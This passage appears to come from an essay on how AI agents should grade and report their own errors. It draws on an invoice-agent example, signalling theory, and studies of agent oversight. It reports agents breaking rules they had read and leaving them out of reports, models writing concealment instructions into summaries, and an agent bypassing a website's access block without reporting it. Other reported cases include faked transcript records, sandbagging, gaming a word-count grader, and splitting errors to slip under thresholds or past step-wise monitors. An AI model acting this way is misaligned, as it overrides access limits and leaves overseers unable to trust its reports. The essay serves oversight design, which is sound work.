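The plant experiments don't directly test the saving in the cost model, because participants could only repair a container or leave it, however many colours the alarm had. A digest gives the principal a third option: dealing with something later and more cheaply. At £20, the whole £10 saving comes from that option. The cost model also compares the tiers with the best-placed single line, so its savings don't depend on a badly placed one.

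The experiments are more useful as evidence of how people treat each grade. People responded to almost every red alarm when nearly nine in ten were true, which is a good reason to keep interruptions rare and accurate. They almost entirely ignored yellow warnings, which were right 18% of the time, so people may not read a digest full of weak suspicions.

An agent's principal would work under different conditions. In these experiments, 30% of the containers were faulty and participants had seconds to decide, whereas a principal might see one serious error a month and have days to deal with it. Few principals will be trained as well as the participants, who practised on 60 or 100 containers before the main test. After this practice, the researchers in at least two of the experiments also told participants how accurate each grade was.

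Most of these alarms also graded how likely a problem was, whereas audit-style tiers mainly grade how serious it is. A cockpit study by Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from grades, but Wiczorek and Manzey doubt that it counts as a test of likelihood alarms, because its grades showed how far apart the aircraft were. That may make the negative result more relevant to agent reports.

None of the alarm experiments tested a running total. Each container was a separate problem, so participants couldn't discover that 20 small faults had one cause, the way the owner of the invoice agent could.

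### Tests with AI agents

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) comes closest to testing tiers with an AI agent. In the study, 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

One group approved or rejected every action. An AI model reviewed each action for a second group. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

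The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3 to 26). The rules cut prompts from 18 to 10.9 per person, but they did not reliably save time once the time spent writing the rules was included.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, or 81%. This postponed most decisions, and participants later made many of them badly. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

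This suggests that a middle grade can do harm, because people used it to put off a decision. But "ask" is an interruption, not a digest, and the study had no option for the agent to go ahead and report later. The three designs also differed in several ways, so the result can't be attributed to the number of grades alone.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) sets out a test of a single line. It gives coding agents a repair task that runs into a fault, some with a tool for handing the problem to a person and some without. It looks for two mistakes: carrying on after there is enough evidence that the repair is blocked, and giving up when the agent could still have succeeded. This compares one line with none. A third group that could also leave a note and carry on would show whether a middle option reduces both mistakes or just lets agents avoid choosing.

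Some designers have moved away from a fixed line after experience with working systems. *Morae* (2025) describes an agent that operates apps for blind and low-vision users, and either pauses for the user's decision or carries on. Users disagreed about when it should pause, so the developers propose scoring each step and adjusting the threshold for each user and situation. A payment would trigger a pause more easily than scrolling down a page. Even with a graded score, the agent would still only pause or carry on, so this is a movable single line rather than a set of tiers.

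The right threshold is unknown. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review, suggests that people are most useful at decision points and anomalies, but says that its examples do not establish the correct threshold, especially for someone who supervises many agents at once. It calls for measuring what people detect, how well they intervene, how long it takes and whether they can repair the damage. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also prioritize studying how people's oversight of agents changes in real use.

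### The case for one line

A principal can learn a single line in one sentence, such as "tell me about anything over £200". She can also easily check whether the agent follows it by looking for unreported events over £200. With tiers, she has to remember two amounts and a list of exceptions, and an agent can technically follow the rules while reporting something in the wrong place.

Some of this simplicity comes from using an amount that anyone can see, such as the recorded size of an invoice error. The expected harm *s* is an estimate, so a single line based on *s* would be almost as hard to check as two. Software outside the agent can also compare an invoice error with two amounts as easily as with one.

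More tiers also mean more boundaries to argue about. In hospital software, these arguments have gone on for decades. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no clear consensus on how many severity levels there should be or what to call them. One proposal has five categories, while the US Veterans Administration uses two. One expert thought an interaction should count as more severe if the doctor could easily prescribe something else, which would make the grade depend on more than the danger.

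Tiers create more boundary disputes than a single line does, but most of them don't matter much. In the cost model, a £90 matter belongs just inside the interruption tier, where it costs £34.50. Putting it in the digest instead costs £38, which is only £3.50 more. A matter on the wrong side of the upper boundary costs an extra 35p for each pound between it and the boundary. The extra cost per pound is 60p at the lower boundary and 95p with a single line, where the agent's only alternative to an interruption is silence.

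A more serious objection is that matters may drift into the middle grade. An agent that is unsure whether to interrupt may put a matter in the digest, and a designer tired of complaints about interruptions may do the same. Neither has hidden anything, so the habit is easy to excuse. But a matter with an expected harm of £500 costs £202 in the digest instead of £55, and the extra £147 cancels out the savings from about 15 correctly graded matters of £20.

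With a single line, the same matter would cost £500 if the agent wrongly kept quiet, £445 more than an interruption. Large errors therefore cost less in total with tiers, unless the digest makes such mistakes more than three times as common. That could happen, since a digest entry feels much safer than silence, but nobody seems to have measured it.

The principal can at least watch for drift in the share of reports assigned to each tier. *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operation's Human-Computer Interaction Technologies* (2021) cites industrial guidance that about 5% of alarms should have emergency priority, 15% high and 80% low. Those proportions may not suit an agent, and a fixed quota would make it invent emergencies in a quiet month or hide them in a bad one. But a sudden change in the proportions is a good reason to read a sample of digest entries and check which should have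 been interruptions.

An agent that handles ten matters a month probably doesn't need a digest, because the principal could hear about all of them. The same goes for an agent whose every mistake is irreversible. The case for tiers is strongest when an agent makes many moderate errors that someone can still fix a few days later. A principal who isn't sure which kind of agent she has could start with a single line, have the agent log every error below it for a month, and count how many she would have wanted to know about.

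## Can an agent be trusted to grade its own errors?

In an audit, the auditor grades management's errors and answers to the audit committee. Auditors' ethical codes treat reviewing one's own work as a threat to independence. An AI agent with reporting tiers reviews its own work, like a finance director who keeps the auditor's list of misstatements. When the invoice agent makes a mistake, it decides how serious the mistake is, and so whether the owner hears about it today, on Friday or never.

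Each extra tier gives the agent another way to understate an error. With a single reporting threshold, the agent can play down a £1,500 mistake only by not reporting it, and anyone who discovers that will call it concealment. With tiers, the agent could put the same mistake in the digest or among the trivial items, and this could look like a difference of opinion about how serious the mistake was.

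### How many grades can the owner believe?

A standard economic model of this problem comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), in which a sender with private information reports to a receiver, who must act on the report. Here the sender is the agent and the receiver is the owner. The agent knows how serious each error is on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (as bad as possible), with every value equally likely. The owner wants her response to match the seriousness of the error, while the agent prefers a response that is milder by an amount *b*. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the owner's actual response and the response that party prefers.

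Suppose *b* is 0.1, and the owner asks the agent to call every error above 0.5 "serious" and the rest "minor". If she believes the reports, she responds at 0.25 to a minor error and at 0.75 to a serious one, the middle of each range. If the agent makes an error of 0.55, it prefers a response of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25 than to 0.75, so it reports the error as minor. It does the same with every error up to 0.6.

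Once the owner realises this, she responds more strongly to "minor" errors, and the agent's boundary moves again, eventually settling at 0.7. She then responds at 0.35 and 0.85, and for an error of exactly 0.7 the agent does equally well with either label.

In general, each grade has to be 4*b* wider than the next more serious one. If the most serious grade has width *w*, then *N* grades fill the whole scale when

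*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1

Since *w* must be above zero, *N* grades are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

| Difference in interests, *b* | Most grades the owner can believe | What each grade covers, mildest first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0–0.36, 0.36–0.64, 0.64–0.84, 0.84–0.96, 0.96–1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.7, 0.7–1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0–1 |

When *b* is 0.25, the agent gives every error the same label, so the owner learns nothing from the label. The three outcomes in the invoice design (leave out, digest, interrupt) are believable only if *b* is below one-twelfth (about 0.083). If *b* is 0.1, an owner who offers the agent three grades gets only two grades' worth of information.

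The mildest grade, "trivial", always covers the largest part of the scale. Even at 0.02, it covers more than a third, while the most serious grade covers 4%. The owner can therefore largely trust an admission of a serious error, but should be warier of a claim that an error was trivial.

These limits apply when the owner can't check the agent's reports and the agent faces no penalty for false ones. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a rival approach, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which information is verifiable and the sender can withhold it but not lie. An agent that must attach the invoice and the bank record to every entry is closer to that case, because the owner can treat a missing document as a bad sign.

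Nobody seems to have measured *b* for an AI agent, and a language model may not have a stable interest of the kind the theory needs. Training could still produce something that has the same effect. If a company trains its agent on how satisfied users are with finished tasks, the agent may score better when its reports play down mistakes. The theory also assumes that the agent knows how serious its errors are, but an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may honestly grade a disastrous error as trivial.

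### What agents say when nobody asks

When agents break a rule, they have often identified it first. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 openly available models office tasks that they could finish only by breaking a rule, such as sending a payment that still lacked a second signature. In runs with instructions to keep going until the task was done, the agents broke 43.6% of the rules that appeared in an internal document. They had nearly always opened the document first, and in 87 of 98 violations that an AI judge examined, the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before breaking it. The final reports often didn't disclose the violation.

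Agents broke the same rules in only 8.5% of runs when the user stated them in the instruction. The experiment didn't test reporting rules, but it suggests that the owner should put hers in the agent's instructions rather than in a policy document the agent has to look up.

How candid an agent is seems to depend on the model. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that nearly every agent that cheated knew what it was doing, but what the agents told the user varied widely by model. An owner who switches models can't assume that the new one will report like the old one.

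*Truthgate* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, programming repairs that a contradictory test made impossible, then checked the model's reports against the researchers' own record of what it had done. The model didn't hide a failure in any of 36 runs. The repairs were small, though, and with so few runs the true rate of hidden failures could still be as high as about 8%.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim about its work and the agent admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. In one case, the agent had changed the code as it said, but the change hadn't fixed the database fault, and this came out only because the user checked. These cases can't show how common false reports are, because they exclude claims that nobody questioned.

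Errors can also disappear during long tasks, when an agent runs out of room for its earlier work, writes itself a summary and continues from that. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) reports that while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model added instructions to these summaries to conceal mistakes from the user. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that one agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed to invent plausible values and mention this only if the user asked.

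OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored for GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% for its later model, GPT-6 Astra. That is an eightfold drop, but both figures come from training, not customer use. A single such summary could also cause a lasting error in a running total. If the invoice agent's summary leaves out the duplicate £600 payment, the agent may never count it again.

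The owner could instead ask the agent in general terms whether it behaves badly. Researchers have tried this with models that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that the models' descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour, and that they described themselves as less harmful after further training made them so. But *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that the descriptions could differ from the behaviour, depending on the subject of the bad examples. Both papers warn against relying on self-reports alone.

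### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train honesty directly. A version of GPT-5 Thinking gives its normal answer and then, on request, writes a separate "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the original answer, so during training the model loses nothing by admitting that it cheated.

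In one test, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences that didn't have those lengths, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model admitted that it had missed the word counts. As OpenAI trained the model against this weak grader, its answers fooled the grader more often, but its confessions became more accurate. Eventually it confessed in nearly all the cases where it failed.

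In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model might admit to cheating. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. A model that maximises its reward will use the trick. Lying about it afterwards might also work half the time, but the model can instead show how the trick worked, which a grader can easily confirm. If the grader accepts true confessions more than half the time, confessing earns more reward on average than lying.

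The argument is weaker for errors the model doesn't report. When the model admits an error, the grader knows where to look for evidence, but to check a claim that "nothing else went wrong", the grader has to search the whole answer. That claim is usually the dangerous one in tiered reporting.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all runs, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed would be higher. It would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half the runs, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI found that most of the failures to confess came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

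The follow-up by Barak and colleagues is more informative about grading, because they separated confessions that only mentioned the bad behaviour from those that also counted it as a failure. Some confessions listed the behaviour under "uncertainties and conflicts" without saying that it had broken an instruction. This is like the invoice agent putting an error in the digest when it should have interrupted someone. After training, the model more often classed the behaviour as a failure.

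The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model had read that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the cases the judge counted as misses, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay under the limit. An owner who read such a report would know about the errors but underrate them, because she would take them for honest mistakes.

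OpenAI describes the method as a proof of concept and did not use it in large-scale training. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer honestly about what people ask but not confess to things they didn't know to ask about. The tests were designed to make the model misbehave, not to give it a reason to lie about the misbehavior afterwards.

### An intrusion that cost almost nothing

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into non-public files on a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, the website had blocked its access to some of the information, and the agent got round the restriction. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and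 that the website holds no individual patients' data.

The intrusion had almost no direct cost, so it would have counted as trivial under a dollar threshold. An override based on the type of incident, like the invoice agent's rule about the staff folder, would have sent it to a person at once.

The agent doesn't seem to have reported the intrusion. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, while searching for misbehaviour by its models, and neither TechRadar nor ITPro mentions any report from the agent. If the agent did note what it had done in its output, nobody acted on it before then. The Australian government hadn't noticed the intrusion either, and its investigation will look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

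OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the government, in an email to a public mailbox. The company said it needed the time to validate and investigate the facts. But it was also deciding how urgent its own product's error was, so the conflict of interest remains when a person takes over the grading.

### Splitting an error into trivial pieces

A £1,000 loss is far above the invoice agent's £40 threshold for errors with one cause. But if the agent recorded it as 26 errors of about £38.50, each with a different cause, none would get its own entry.

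Grouping by cause therefore works only if the agent doesn't choose the causes. Separate software could group errors by facts from the payment records, such as the supplier, contract or software setting. The 26 pieces would probably share at least one of these, so they would show up as a single £1,000 entry. The last line of the digest is a second safeguard, since "26 other errors, £1,000 in total" would look very odd to an owner who is used to seeing £31.

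Splitting can also happen without any intent to mislead. If several copies of the agent each handle part of a job, each one sees only its own small error. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that got around a security check through a series of steps, each of which could look acceptable by itself. The agent told the user what it was doing, so the user had a chance to object, but a monitor that judged one step at a time could easily have missed the workaround.

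### An agent that knows its thresholds

An agent needs to know the thresholds to grade its errors, but an agent that knows a threshold is £40 can keep its errors at £39. Auditors are more careful about what they disclose. ISA 260, the standard on communicating with boards, warns that disclosing the nature and timing of detailed procedures can make them too predictable to work.

Yet a UK finance director can often guess next year's materiality amounts from the last published audit report. The director doesn't know which invoices the auditor will check. The owner can likewise tell the agent about the £40 line but not which items she will check.

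She could also take the grading away from the agent. The agent would record the facts of every error, and separate software would apply thresholds the agent never sees. This works well for late fees and duplicate payments, because their amounts are in the records. It works less well for errors that need judgement, and a capable agent might still infer the thresholds from the owner's reactions. OpenAI warns that a model that works over long periods can learn the blind spots of an approval system.

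### A separate reviewer

A second person or AI model could regrade the agent's errors. Suppose the agent understates 10% of its serious errors. If the reviewer misses 20% of those at random, 2% of the serious errors remain understated. If the reviewer runs on the same AI model as the agent and shares its misunderstandings, it might miss 80% of them, which leaves 8% understated, so the second check would achieve very little.

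The reviewer should also work from the original records instead of the agent's description of them. An agent that misread the dairy's contract will describe the delivery charges as correct, and a reviewer who reads only that description can't catch the mistake. But the reviewer also needs the agent's report. In the *Truthgate* pilot, when only the record of the agent's actions was used, nine runs were labeled as falsely claiming success. In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report.

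OpenAI built a reviewer of this kind after it paused internal use of a long-running model. The monitor follows the whole task and can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

In one of the missed cases, the agent had tried and failed, without any good reason, to log in to other employees' computing resources. Even if OpenAI is right that no harm came of it, an owner with a rule about unauthorised access would want to hear about it the same day, so she should choose the reviewer herself, just as she sets the £2,000 limit.

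### Logs the agent can't edit

A reviewer who works from records needs them to be genuine. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites an investigation which found that about 7% of the transcripts contained fake records of the agent using a tool. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts.

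Those agents were in an unusual setting and had already broken out of their limits, so the rate for an invoice agent is probably far lower. But protecting the records takes little work. The owner can get the list of payments from the bank's statement and the record of file access from the computer's own log, and the agent should not have permission to change either. In *Truthgate*, the host computer logged every change to the files and reran the original tests itself.

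An uneditable log proves that an event happened, but someone still has to decide whether it matters. The log would look the same whether an agent opened a staff folder by mistake or to search for salaries.

### Sampling below the trivial line

When an agent grades its own errors, its owner has more reason than an auditor to recheck the errors it graded as trivial. She can pick which ones to recheck from the agent's record of them.

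Suppose the list has 200 hidden items and ten of them belong in a higher tier. The bookkeeper draws 5% of the list at random, which is ten items. The chance that none of the ten is misgraded is

190/200 × 189/199 × 188/198 × … × 181/191 ≈ 0.59

so the chance of finding at least one is about 41%.

| Misgraded items among the 200 | 10 drawn | 20 drawn | 51 drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 26% |
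| 10 | 41% | 66% | 95% |
| 20 | 66% | 89% | over 99% |

A single check has only a 41% chance of finding a misgraded item, but repeated checks raise that chance. If the agent keeps misgrading at the same rate and the bookkeeper draws ten items from each new list of 200, the chance that she has found at least one misgraded item reaches 79% after three lists and 96% after six. These figures assume that she recognises every misgraded item she draws. If she recognises only four in five, the chance for a single list falls from 41% to about 34%.

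As the first row of the table shows, an agent that hides one disastrous error among 199 harmless ones has a 95% chance of getting past a random sample of ten. Random sampling is likely to catch repeated misgrading but can easily miss a single case, so matters such as unauthorised access need an automatic alert from the access log, regardless of how the agent grades them.

The bookkeeper also can't sample an error that the agent never listed. Her other check covers part of this gap because she picks its 149 payments from the month's bank payments, regardless of what the agent listed. Missed payments need a third check, for example against the suppliers' statements.

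If one of her ten draws is misgraded, she can project that rate to the whole list, as auditors do with a sample, and estimate that 20 of the 200 items are misgraded. In this example that is twice the true number, because ten draws are too few for a good estimate. The misgraded item is still a reason to check more items, starting with those that share its supplier or date.

The owner then has to decide what consequences the discovery should have for the agent. If every reported error brings the agent closer to losing its freedom to pay bills, an agent trained or selected to keep that freedom will do better by reporting less. OpenAI's confession training avoids this by never punishing the model for an admission. The owner could do something similar by leaving the agent's permissions alone after it properly reports a £600 mistake, but approving every payment herself for a month if she finds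 one of that size among the trivial items.

Many agents don't learn from one month to the next, so a month of approvals may teach this one nothing, but it protects her money while she finds out what else the agent has misgraded. If she is choosing between two companies' agents, the one that reports fewer errors may be leaving more of them out of its reports. She would do better to run both for a month and compare the errors her bookkeeper finds.
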